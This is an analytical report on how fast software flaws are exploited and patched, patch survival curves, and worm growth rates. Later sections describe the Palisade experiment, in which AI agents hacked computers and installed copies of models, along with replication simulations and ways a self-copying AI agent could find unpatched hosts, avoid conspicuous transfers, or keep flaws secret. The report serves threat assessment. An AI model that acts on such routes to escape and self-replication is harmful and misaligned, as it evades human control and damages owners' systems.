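### Why the measures of time-to-exploit seem to conflict

Time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to the flaw's first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. When it is long, owners have a chance to install the patch before anybody attacks.

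Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It fell again to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, which Kutscher takes to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. Garrity, who works for the security-data company VulnCheck, found what looks like the opposite. Among flaws with known attacks, the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Yet his median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

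| | Mandiant's mean | Garrity's share and median |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Release of the patch | Publication of the CVE |
| Clock stops | First known attack | Earliest evidence of an attack |
| Flaws included | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracks | 495 flaws newly known to be exploited, of any age |
| Latest result | −7 days (2025, estimated) | 23.43% on or before publication; median 80 days (first half of 2026) |

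The age of the flaws probably explains most of the difference between minus seven and 80 days. Mandiant's 2023 figure covers 138 flaws that became public that year, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. A flaw from 2023 that attackers first use in 2026 can't appear in such a sample, so the average is too short, for the same reason that the average signature lag is. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) includes older flaws, and 148 of its 495 had been public for more than a year before anyone had evidence of an attack.

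A mean also measures something different from a median or a share. Suppose attackers used seven flaws 20 days before the patch, and three others 10, 20 and 40 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, although the patch came first in three of the ten cases. A few very early attacks can pull a mean below zero but barely move a median.

Garrity's two results are also compatible, because the share depends only on the earliest attacks, while the median depends on the middle of the list. About 200 flaws joined the list within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in the earlier periods he compares, so the median probably fell because of flaws that attackers took longer than a month to use. Better reporting could also explain part of the fall, since the measured time ends only when somebody publishes evidence of the attack.

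The long decline in Mandiant's average also calls for some caution. According to an article from the security company Duo, the average for 2021 and 2022 was 32 days, although attackers had used 62% of the flaws before a patch existed. If the average included those flaws, attackers must have taken an average of at least 84 days to use the other 38%. That is possible, but the earlier averages may instead have left out attacks that came before a patch, which would make them not comparable with the average of minus seven days. Attacks before a patch are not new in any case. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) studied 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant and found that attackers had used most of them before a patch was available.

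All these measures leave out flaws with no known attacks, which are the great majority. Additions to VulnCheck's list amounted to 1.4% of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026. So the typical flaw is not under attack a week before its patch. But a self-copying program needs only one widespread flaw, and attackers were already exploiting the three most often exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2025 investigations before patches existed. One was in Microsoft's SharePoint server software. At least two groups exploited it before the patch, and three more did afterwards.

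### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find flaws in widely used software on its own. In its first month, the project found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical in severity (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws and publishes running totals.

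By July, Garrity had traced 126 published CVEs to the findings, which then numbered about 23,000. The security expert Bruce Schneier also found the results odd. He welcomed the discoveries in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), but pointed out that almost none of the flaws had a patch and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

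In the table, the figure for the May findings comes from Garrity, the other May counts come from Anthropic's dashboard as Openwall (2026) recorded them, and the later counts come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
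| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Some of the difference arises because many reports are recent. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, more than 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch over five months later. In Huang and colleagues' sample, developers had patched two-thirds of the flaws within 30 days of disclosure. The comparison is rough, because Huang and colleagues counted from public disclosure and Anthropic's reports are private, but it gives no sign that AI has shortened the wait for a patch so far.

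The first delay comes before maintainers learn of a possible flaw. It may be a false alarm, so Anthropic pays outside security firms to reproduce it and judge how serious it is. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers. Anthropic reported another 3,225 without this check. It says human review is the bottleneck.

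The maintainers are the second bottleneck. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to a passage that longform.social quotes. Low-quality bug reports written with AI were already taking up their time.

Anthropic's counts may also overstate the AI's accuracy from a maintainer's point of view. The 6,009 confirmed flaws include some that had already been reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Anthropic had published by September. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, but the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. He also found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws,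 but its detailed list showed only 202. VulnCheck and Anthropic both sell products in this field, so neither is neutral, but these discrepancies are in Anthropic's own records.

### A published CVE is not a fix

Comparing 23,000 findings with 126 CVEs makes the gap look wider than it is, because a maintainer can release a patch without requesting a CVE. Of the 97 flaws that maintainers had patched by 22 May, nine had neither a CVE nor a GitHub Security Advisory, a notice that a project can publish on GitHub. A CVE can also appear before the flaw is patched. Sridharkumar and colleagues found six such cases among their 94, with a median wait of 63 days between disclosure and patch.

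One flaw can also have several identifiers. For example, a single finding in the operating system FreeBSD has two CVE numbers in Anthropic's list. By November the findings had 733 identifiers (230 CVEs and 503 advisories) and 629 patches. The number of patches is therefore the better measure of progress, although it doesn't show how many owners have installed them.

### Whether AI could write the patches as well

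If people are the bottleneck, AI might help by writing the fixes. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested this by having automated systems find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and patched 43. That is a far higher share of the flaws found than Glasswing's, but the contest left out much of the work, since the organisers already knew which flaws were real and no maintainer was responsible for the changes afterwards. The result suggests that AI can write patches faster, which was the slowest step in Huang and colleagues' difficult cases. It doesn't show that maintainers could review and release thousands of such patches any sooner.

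A self-copying AI agent that searched for software flaws itself would avoid most of these delays. It could check whether a flaw is real by trying it on a machine, and it would lose little by guessing wrong. It would have no reason to report what it found, so the maintainers might not start work on a patch until somebody noticed the attacks.

Garrity expects access to advanced models to help defenders more than attackers for now. Of 1,061 published flaws that people had found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%), about the same proportion as for flaws in general. This is somewhat reassuring about flaws that defenders find first and publish. But the count can't include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret, which matter most here.

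### Blocking a flaw before the patch is ready

Defenders can sometimes block an attack before a full repair is ready. In 2015 an Android flaw known as Stagefright exposed almost a billion devices, and the maker had no patch until months after the discovery. Until then, users could block the worst form of the attack by stopping their phones from downloading picture messages automatically. Such workarounds are quick, but Huang and colleagues found one for only 25.2% of the flaws they examined, because most programs have no setting that switches off just the faulty part.

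Their own tool, Talos, adds the missing switches. It searches a program for its error-handling code, then makes the faulty function report an error instead of running. The developer needs to know only which function contains the flaw, not why it fails. In tests on 11 real flaws, the workaround stopped the attack every time. Huang and colleagues estimate that the method could block 75.1% of potential flaws, including about 54% where users would lose no more than they do with an ordinary workaround.

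This would suit a long queue of unpatched flaws, since it removes most of the slow work of understanding each one. However, it disables part of the program and may sometimes shut down the whole program. Owners might accept that for a few days during an outbreak, but probably not for the months that some patches take.

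## Installing patches

Once a patch is out, owners still have to install it. Researchers have timed this step since at least 2001, when the worm Code Red broke into web servers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Moore, Shannon and colleagues found that most hosts took 16 days to remove the flaw and that thousands were still unpatched after six weeks. The worm was in the news for much of that time, so owners had an unusually clear warning.

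Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Durumeric and colleagues (2014) scanned the web for it after its disclosure on 7 April 2014. Two days after disclosure, 11% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable, down from an estimated 24–55% at the start. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of the sites were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure.

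Patching was worse for programs on ordinary computers. Nappa and colleagues (2015) used Symantec's records of 8.4 million machines to track the patching of 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, including web browsers and document readers. In the median case, at most 14% of the vulnerable machines had the patch by the time an exploit came out.

Most newer figures come from companies that sell security products and benefit commercially from a gloomy picture. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* gives a half-life of 159 days for all kinds of flaws. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, compiles an annual report from data contributed by almost a hundred organisations. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives a median of 43 days for flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers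 have used. Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching flaws, supplied some of Verizon's data and published a longer analysis, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026).

Programmers also have to install patches, because most programs contain packages that somebody else wrote. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (Yang-Smith and Abdellatif, 2025) measured how long the makers of Java packages kept releasing versions that relied on a flawed package after a fix was available.

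| Population | Starting event | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts open to Code Red, 2001 | The outbreak | Time for most hosts to remove the flaw | 16 days; thousands unpatched after six weeks |
| Encrypted sites among the million most popular (Heartbleed) | Public disclosure | Share still vulnerable | 11% after two days; 3% after almost two months |
| 8.4 million computers, ten programs (Nappa and colleagues) | Patch release | Median share of vulnerable machines patched when an exploit appears | At most 14% |
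| Over 500 firms, all flaws (Empirical Security, vendor) | First day on which the flaw is counted as open | Half-life | 159 days |
| Organisations, known-exploited flaws (Verizon, vendor) | Detection of the flaw | Median time to a full fix | 32 days, then 43 in the 2026 report |
| Machines in over 10,000 organisations, known-exploited flaws (Qualys, vendor) | CISA lists the flaw | Share still open on day seven | 56% in 2022; 63% in 2025 |
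| Java packages that depend on a flawed package (Yang-Smith and Abdellatif) | Patch release | Median time to the last release that still has the flaw | 151 days |

### Why 43 and 159 days can both be right

Verizon's 43 days covers flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use, while Empirical Security's 159 days covers mostly flaws that are not on it. By February 2026, CISA had listed 1,517 of the 315,354 flaws published to date, or about one in two hundred. Owners have more reason to patch the listed flaws quickly, because they know attackers use them and many organisations must meet a deadline. A self-copying program could use an unlisted flaw that owners patch slowly, and they would speed up only after somebody noticed the attacks.

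The two figures probably also cover different cases. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. If fewer than half of all cases are fully fixed, the median for all cases falls after the study ends. The 43-day figure therefore probably covers only the cases that were fully fixed, while a half-life also counts those still open.

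Verizon appears to count organisations, while Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. Qualys reports that owners closed 91.1% of cases over the same twelve months. This can be consistent with Verizon's 26% because a full fix requires an organisation to patch every affected machine. An organisation that patches 95 of its 100 machines has closed 95% of its cases but has not fully fixed the flaw. If every machine had an independent 91.1% chance of getting the patch, an organisation with ten affected machines would patch all ten only 39% of the time. Machines in one organisation are not independent, but the share of organisations that patch every machine should still be lower than the share of machines patched.

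Totals also depend on which products have the most installations. Tenable, another vendor that contributes data, sorted the listed flaws by product type in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines were still unpatched. Qualys's total can look much better because it gives the most weight to products with millions of installations, and owners patch many of those quickly.

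The rise from 32 to 43 days may be smaller than it looks. GreyNoise (2025), also a security vendor, reported from Verizon's previous edition that the median was 32 days for edge devices (those that connect an organisation to the internet, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways) and 38 days for all known-exploited flaws. If Verizon's new figure covers all of these flaws, the like-for-like rise is five days instead of eleven. Verizon may have recalculated the earlier figure, but the 38% it reports as fully fixed in the previous year is the share for all listed flaws, while the share for edge devices was 54%.

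Mean patching times are also hard to interpret, because a minority of extremely late owners can raise the mean far above the median. Scott Caveza of Tenable said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon's DBIR Reveals 34% Jump in Vulnerability Exploitation* that the average time to patch the 17 edge-device flaws in that earlier edition was 209 days. The median for the same flaws was 32 days.

### A survival curve for ten machines

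A survival curve is the best way to show the late cases, since it plots the share of cases still open at each point in time. The method was developed in medicine to track patient survival, but here the open cases are unpatched machines, so a high curve means that many machines are still exposed.

Take ten invented machines with the same flaw, which an owner watches for a year after the patch comes out.

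| Day | What happens | Machines still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The maker releases the patch | 10 |
| 3 | The owner patches one machine | 9 |
| 5 | One more | 8 |
| 7 | One more | 7 |
| 9 | One more | 6 |
| 60 | One more | 5 |
| 120 | One more | 4 |
| 200 | One more | 3 |
| 365 | The year ends | 3 |

The owner has patched seven of the ten machines, and the median time for those seven was nine days. A report could correctly give nine days as the median time to patch, even though six of the ten machines were still unpatched on day nine. It took until day 60 to patch half of the ten.

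The median of closed cases can even improve while the defence gets worse. Suppose the next year the owner again patches four machines on days 3, 5, 7 and 9 but never patches the other six. The median falls from nine days to six because the slow cases are no longer counted. Staff who are judged on that median have a reason to leave the difficult machines unpatched.

Some machines also disappear during a study, for instance because the owner scraps them or removes the scanning software. Nobody then knows whether they ever got the patch. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, lets each machine count for as long as it was under observation:

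S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula has one factor for each date up to *t* on which somebody patched a machine. For each such date, *n* is the number of machines still open and under observation just before it, and *d* is the number patched on it. Suppose one of the six open machines drops out of observation on day 30. On day 60 the owner patches one of the remaining five, so the curve drops by a fifth, from 60% to 48%. Counting the lost machine as patched would have given 40%, and counting it as open 50%.

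The estimate assumes that machines that stop reporting to the scanner are like those that keep reporting. This is doubtful, because a machine that stops reporting may well be one that nobody maintains, in which case the true curve is higher. The estimate also leaves out machines that were never in the scanner's records.

Qualys's report illustrates the bias. In its main part, 56% of cases were still open on day seven in 2022 and 63% in 2025. In its appendix, which explicitly includes cases that never closed, the figures are 61.5% and 68.1%. Qualys attributes small differences to the dates, because the main part uses calendar years and the appendix uses years that start in November. But the gap is large by day 90, when 11.9% of cases were still open in the main part and 20.6% in the appendix.

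The appendix figures roughly match the main curve when the never-closed cases are excluded. The shares become about 57% and 65% for day seven, and 13% for day 91. The main curve therefore probably covers only flaws that were eventually fixed. If so, the often-quoted 56% and 63% are too favourable to defenders. The appendix is the better source for estimating how many machines a worm could find.

Empirical Security reports a half-life of 159 days and a mean of about 183 days, but the mean also seems to leave out many of the unfixed cases. If owners patched at a constant rate, that half-life would imply a mean of about 229 days, and a long tail should raise it further.

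### Whether owners have become slower

Qualys's survival curves, which track the share of cases still open over time, improved for three years and then got worse. Twenty-eight days after CISA listed a flaw, 27% of cases were still open in the year to October 2024, and 35% in the following year. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), the head of Qualys's research unit says that defenders had more to do but did not slow down. The number of cases rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, while the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days.

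That median covers only closed cases, so it could have stayed at nine days even if owners had abandoned the difficult ones. A better test starts the clock when a scan first finds the flaw on the machine. By that measure, the share of cases still open after a week rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%. Measured from CISA's listing, it rose by 8.1 percentage points, but about five of those points were already present on the day of the listing. Much of the decline therefore came from owners fixing a smaller share of cases before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6% to 12.1%. The number of these early fixes rose by 30%, but the total number of cases grew much faster. Individual organisations also had more to patch. According to CyberScoop, Verizon found that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

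Abbasi also relays a suggestion from Verizon that patching may have a "speed of light", a limit that no process dependent on human approval can beat. In each of the four years, about 60% of cases were still open a week after detection, despite new tools and tighter rules. This stable average is weak evidence of a limit, because the mix of machines changed and some groups were far faster or slower than the average. Qualys also sells the automation that it says would overcome such a limit.

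### The long tail

Section 1's half-life formula assumes that owners patch the same percentage of the remaining unpatched machines every day, but in Qualys's latest curve that percentage varies. The last column below shows the half-life that would produce the decline in each period.

| Days since CISA's listing | Share open at start | Share open at end | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 28 | 85.8% | 35.0% | 22 days |
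| 28 to 91 | 35.0% | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 91 to 182 | 20.6% | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 182 to 280 | 13.4% | 9.7% | 210 days |
| 280 to 364 | 9.7% | 9.0% | about 780 days |

If patching had continued at the first month's pace, fewer than one case in 100,000 would have been open after a year, but one in eleven still was. The last rows are rough because Qualys could not track the flaws that CISA listed late in the period for a full year. Even so, the slowdown is far too large to be a product of the method.

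The decline in unpatched machines can slow even if owners don't lose interest, because it slows whenever some machines are patched faster than others. Suppose 80 machines have a half-life of ten days and 20 have a half-life of 300 days. After 60 days, only about one of the fast machines is still unpatched, compared with 17 of the slow ones. Almost all the remaining machines are slow, so the combined curve is nearly flat from then on. A half-life measured in the first weeks therefore describes the machines that owners patch readily and is a poor guide to the rest.

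Some machines are patched slowly because nobody is responsible for them. Qualys mentions forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment that staff installed without telling the IT department. A warning can help when a machine has an owner who has not noticed the problem. Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of networks with servers still vulnerable to Heartbleed, and waited until later to notify a comparison group. The emails raised the patching rate by 47%, although many of the servers stayed vulnerable.

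Other machines can't easily be taken out of service. Installing a patch on a router, for example, may require a restart that cuts off everyone who depends on it, so organisations wait for an agreed maintenance period and test the patch first. Qualys found that the median time to patch was 232 days for one flaw in the software of Cisco's network equipment, 125 days for one in the application server WebLogic, and 116 days for one in the backup software Veeam. These are often the systems an organisation depends on most, so patching them is important, but organisations hesitate to risk disrupting them.

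Flawed code inside other products is the hardest to patch, because the owner may not know it is there. Durumeric and colleagues found Heartbleed in more than 70 embedded device models and software packages. The owner of a printer or video-conferencing unit that contains OpenSSL can't simply install a new version. The device's maker has to build and release an update, and it may have stopped supporting that model.

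Yang-Smith and Abdellatif's 151 days is one part of this delay. It covers the 46,536 cases in which a fixed package already existed when the flaw became public, but the makers of a dependent package adopted it only afterwards. Where the flaw became public before there was a fix, the median was 249 days, also counted from the fix. Both figures count only up to the last vulnerable release. The first safe release came later, and users of the dependent package then had to install it. In almost a third of all cases, however, the makers had adopted the fix before the flaw became public.

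Flawed code can also survive on a machine whose owner has installed a patch for it. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. Patches for the two programs came out up to 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days, and many machines received one patch without the other. They also showed that an attacker could start an old copy of a program that the user no longer used but had never removed. A survey that covers only the newest copy would count such a machine as safe.

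### Automatic updates

A program that updates itself avoids many of these delays, because nobody has to read a warning or find time to install the patch. The program periodically checks its maker's server for a newer version, downloads it, verifies the maker's digital signature and starts using it at the next restart. In Nappa and colleagues' study of browsers and other desktop programs, programs with an automatic updater had significantly shorter median times to patch.

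Qualys's data on organisations support the same conclusion. For laptops, desktops and the programs on them, which companies usually patch automatically, the median time to close a flaw was consistently under 14 days, even for flaws with more than 12 million cases. The Cisco, WebLogic and Veeam flaws took four to eight months. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because a laptop is also easier to restart than a router.

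The type of machine can't fully explain fast patching. WinRAR, a program for compressing files, runs on the same laptops and desktops but was patched slowly. Its users had to fetch new versions themselves. After a serious flaw in it became public in 2023, organisations took 137 days on average to patch it, and roughly 15% of the vulnerable systems were still unpatched a year later.

Automatic updates can be delayed, and faulty ones can do damage. A machine that is switched off can't update, and many updates wait for a restart that the user keeps postponing. Software makers often send a new version to a small share of users first, so that a mistake doesn't reach everyone at once. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Such failures give administrators of hospitals and factories good reason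 to be wary of automatic updates. Malware can also interfere with the updater, as Conficker did, so automatic updates mainly help machines that are still clean when the patch arrives.

How much patching would restrain a self-copying AI agent depends on where the agent can run. An agent that needs to run a large model on local hardware would look for powerful servers, and servers mostly belong to the slower group. But many powerful servers are in professionally run data centres, whose operators could patch all of them in a day if they considered the threat serious enough. The record for known-exploited flaws reflects ordinary conditions, so it may underestimate what owners would do in an emergency. Code Red is some evidence against this, since thousands of servers stayed vulnerable throughout that emergency.

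### What a half-life hides

A half-life does not measure how many machines remain unpatched. At the end of Qualys's latest year, 47.1 million cases were still open. The number of machines was lower, because one machine can account for several cases. But the last few per cent of a large population may be enough for a program that only needs somewhere to run. Conficker still infected nearly a million machines in 2014, almost six years after its patch was released.

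Patching makes the remaining vulnerable machines harder to find. Suppose one internet address in 1,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine and a worm tries ten addresses a second at random. It finds a victim every 100 seconds on average. Once owners have patched 95% of those machines, finding one takes about 33 minutes. The faster defenders remove copies of the worm, the smaller the share of machines that owners must patch to stop its growth.

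However, not every attacker searches at random. Commercial search engines catalogue devices on the internet and the software they run, and an AI agent could use one to find the machines that are still unpatched. Vulnerable machines also cluster. Durumeric and colleagues found more than half of the servers still open to Heartbleed in only ten of the internet's many networks, so a program that had reached one such server could find others sooner by searching the same network first.

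Old flaws also remain a risk after most owners have dealt with them. GreyNoise, which records attack traffic, finds that attackers return to flaws that defenders had stopped worrying about, and that half of the most heavily used of these flaws are in edge devices. These devices are connected directly to the internet by design, so an attacker can reach them without first getting into the network behind them.

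Each half-life above is for a single flaw, but a program can carry exploits for many. Suppose 20 flaws each remain unpatched on 5% of machines. If the flaws were distributed independently, 64% of machines would have at least one. The true figure would be lower, because machines that miss one patch tend to miss others. Those machines would have many of the 20 flaws at once, so patching any one flaw would barely protect them.

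## How fast worms and self-copying AI replicate

Owners take weeks or months to install a patch, and some never do. How far a program can spread in that time depends on how fast it multiplies. Its doubling time is how long the number of running copies takes to double. Its copy time is the average time a running copy needs to produce another working copy, including failed attempts and the search for a machine.

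Copy time and doubling time are close but not the same. If every copy produced a new one at regular intervals and nobody removed any, the population would double once per copy time. If new copies appeared at random moments with the same average interval, it would double in about 0.69 of the copy time, because copies that appear early start copying sooner. A copy time of one hour therefore means a doubling time of roughly 42 to 60 minutes. Ten doublings multiply the population by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million, so even slow copying produces large numbers if there are enough machines.

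### Worms that people wrote

Researchers have used the traffic sent by several worms to reconstruct the worms' growth. The table's doubling times for Code Red and Slammer come from Moore, Paxson and colleagues, and its figures for Mirai come from Antonakakis and colleagues.

| Worm | Early growth | When defenders noticed | What stopped or slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | Doubled about every 37 minutes; almost 360,000 hosts in 14 hours | They knew a slower version from days earlier | A timer in the worm itself |
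| Slammer, January 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds; at least 75,000 hosts | Within minutes, as networks jammed | Network operators blocked its traffic within hours |
| Mirai, August 2016 | Doubled about every 75 minutes; almost 65,000 devices in 20 hours | Within about a month | Nothing stopped it outright |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Hundreds of thousands of machines within days | The same day | The kill switch, the same day |
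| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Over 500 software packages in about a week | After about a day | The package registry deleted infected versions |

At Code Red's rate of one doubling every 37 minutes, a worm that starts on one machine would reach 360,000 in about eleven and a half hours. Code Red took somewhat longer because it searched at random, and as it spread, more and more of the machines it found were already infected.

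Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines within about ten minutes, too fast for any person to respond. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives the same time for classic worms when it compares them with newer threats. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, so an infected machine could send thousands of copies a second. Its growth slowed after about three minutes, mainly because its own traffic had filled the networks.

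Mirai infected home routers, cameras and similar devices, peaking at about 600,000 infections around four months after it appeared. It was easier to remove than Conficker. According to a report by Anthropic researchers, covered in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, 92% of Mirai infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined the affected customers, and 74% did when nobody notified them. If infections disappeared at a constant rate, their half-lives were about four and seven days, compared with 77 weeks for Conficker. Mirai ran only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it. This probably explains why so many infections ended even when customers weren't notified.

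Shai-Hulud spread differently, by infecting packages in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, and using stolen credentials to infect other packages by the same developers. Each new generation had to wait until somebody installed an infected package, so the worm's speed depended on how often developers updated their software. A second version appeared in November 2025. The security company Wiz counted more than 25,000 GitHub repositories that it had created to hold stolen data, with about 1,000 new ones every half hour at one stage. These counts don't give a doubling time, because they measure repositories of stolen data rather than running copies of the worm. Both versions depended on npm and GitHub, whose staff could delete infected packages and repositories centrally, whereas defenders against Mirai had no central service that could remove it.

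### The Palisade experiment

None of these worms had to install an AI model. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a laboratory that studies the security risks of AI, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* in May 2026. The paper reports what they believe to be the first case of a language model breaking into another computer and installing a working copy of itself there.

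Most runs used two simulated computers on one server. An agent on the first received written instructions to break into the second and set up a model there, with no further human help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests, whether or not it could copy itself. The campaign had over 1,000 runs.

The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Many models refused to take part in some runs. Air and colleagues left those runs out of their success rates, but the last column below counts them as failures.

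| Model | What it installed | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
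| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

The samples are small. Opus 4.6 had 36 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. But the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 in nine months is far too large to be due to chance. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single graphics processor, did as well as GPT-5.4.

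On these easy targets, the main obstacle was installing a working copy after breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the second computer in 64% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. Opus 4.5 gained control in every run but produced a working copy in only 16%. Installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine is ordinary technical work, which AI developers are training their models to do better anyway, so this obstacle may well be the first to disappear.

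Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In a separate test with rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, Qwen3.6-27B made three successive copies in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and did not intervene again.

Those three copies formed a chain, each producing only the next. If every copy, including the original, had kept attacking new machines at the same pace, eight would have been running at the end instead of four. The chain also provides little evidence of how often such a run succeeds. If Qwen3.6-27B had a 33% chance of succeeding at each step, it would succeed three times in a row about once in 27 tries.

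Later generations mostly did worse in the simulated tests. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, but only 9% at the second and 6% at the third, where it started from a computer that an earlier copy had set up. The targets also changed between steps, so the decline doesn't prove that copies lose ability. But sustained growth depends on how often copies succeed, and the first step's success rate may overstate that.

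### Where 13,000 copies in 12 hours comes from

Palisade also published a simulator that chains these results together. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours in a scenario with unlimited targets. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls the 13,000 figure an upper limit because real defences would stop most attempts and a real agent would have to find its own targets.

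The calculation is easy to approximate. If every copy makes one attempt per round and a share *p* of the attempts succeed, the population grows by a factor of 1 + *p* each round. Sixteen rounds of 45 minutes at an 81% success rate give

1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000

The number of copies depends heavily on the success rate. At 33%, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, the same 16 rounds produce about 100 copies, while at 6% they produce between two and three.

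The 81% success rate is also for Opus, while the copies it installed were Qwen3.5-122B. If only the original agent performs like Opus and each copy succeeds 19% of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B did on the first target, 16 rounds produce about 65 copies. To reach 13,000, every infected machine would have to keep using Opus over the internet, through accounts Anthropic could cut off, or the agents would need an open-weight model as good as Opus 4.6 at this task, which Anthropic could not cut off. The simulator is therefore a better guide to what such an open-weight model could do against undefended machines than to what the systems Palisade tested would do.

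### What the test left out

Air and colleagues deliberately made the target computers easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and lacked the usual protections of a real server, such as traffic filters, limits on repeated attempts and intrusion alarms. Each also stored login details in places where real web applications rarely expose them. The instructions named the target, and nobody was trying to stop the agent.

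The target also had to be able to run the model. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two H100s, high-end graphics processors made by Nvidia. The two Qwen3.6 models run on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. Only a small share of servers on the public internet have suitable hardware. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, exploitable and powerful enough, but they did not test this.

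Palisade's results may also understate how well AI can copy itself. Palisade did not train any model for the task or tune its software to a particular model, and a determined attacker could do both.

Outside experts accepted the result but doubted its urgency. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described it as an agent carrying out a series of fairly standard break-in tasks. He thinks a model as powerful as Claude Mythos can't feasibly copy itself today because it needs too much hardware. He is more worried about criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a worm with a planner attached" but considered the rate of improvement new.

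The experts' other objection is that copying a model creates conspicuous traffic. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Slammer, at 376 bytes, had no such delay. A company that never moves files this large should notice the transfer. The objection is weaker for the machines most useful to such an agent, because firms that run AI models transfer large files and start new model servers all the time. Air and colleagues also saw agents download the weights from a public website, in which case the infected machine doesn't send out any large files.

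An AI worm can avoid the size problem by copying only text. Researchers have written prompts that make an AI assistant pass them on to other assistants. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that on a forum where every agent reads every post, a single message reaches all the other agents at once. Such a prompt only takes over existing agents, so it can't infect more agents than other people are running.

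### Tests of the separate steps

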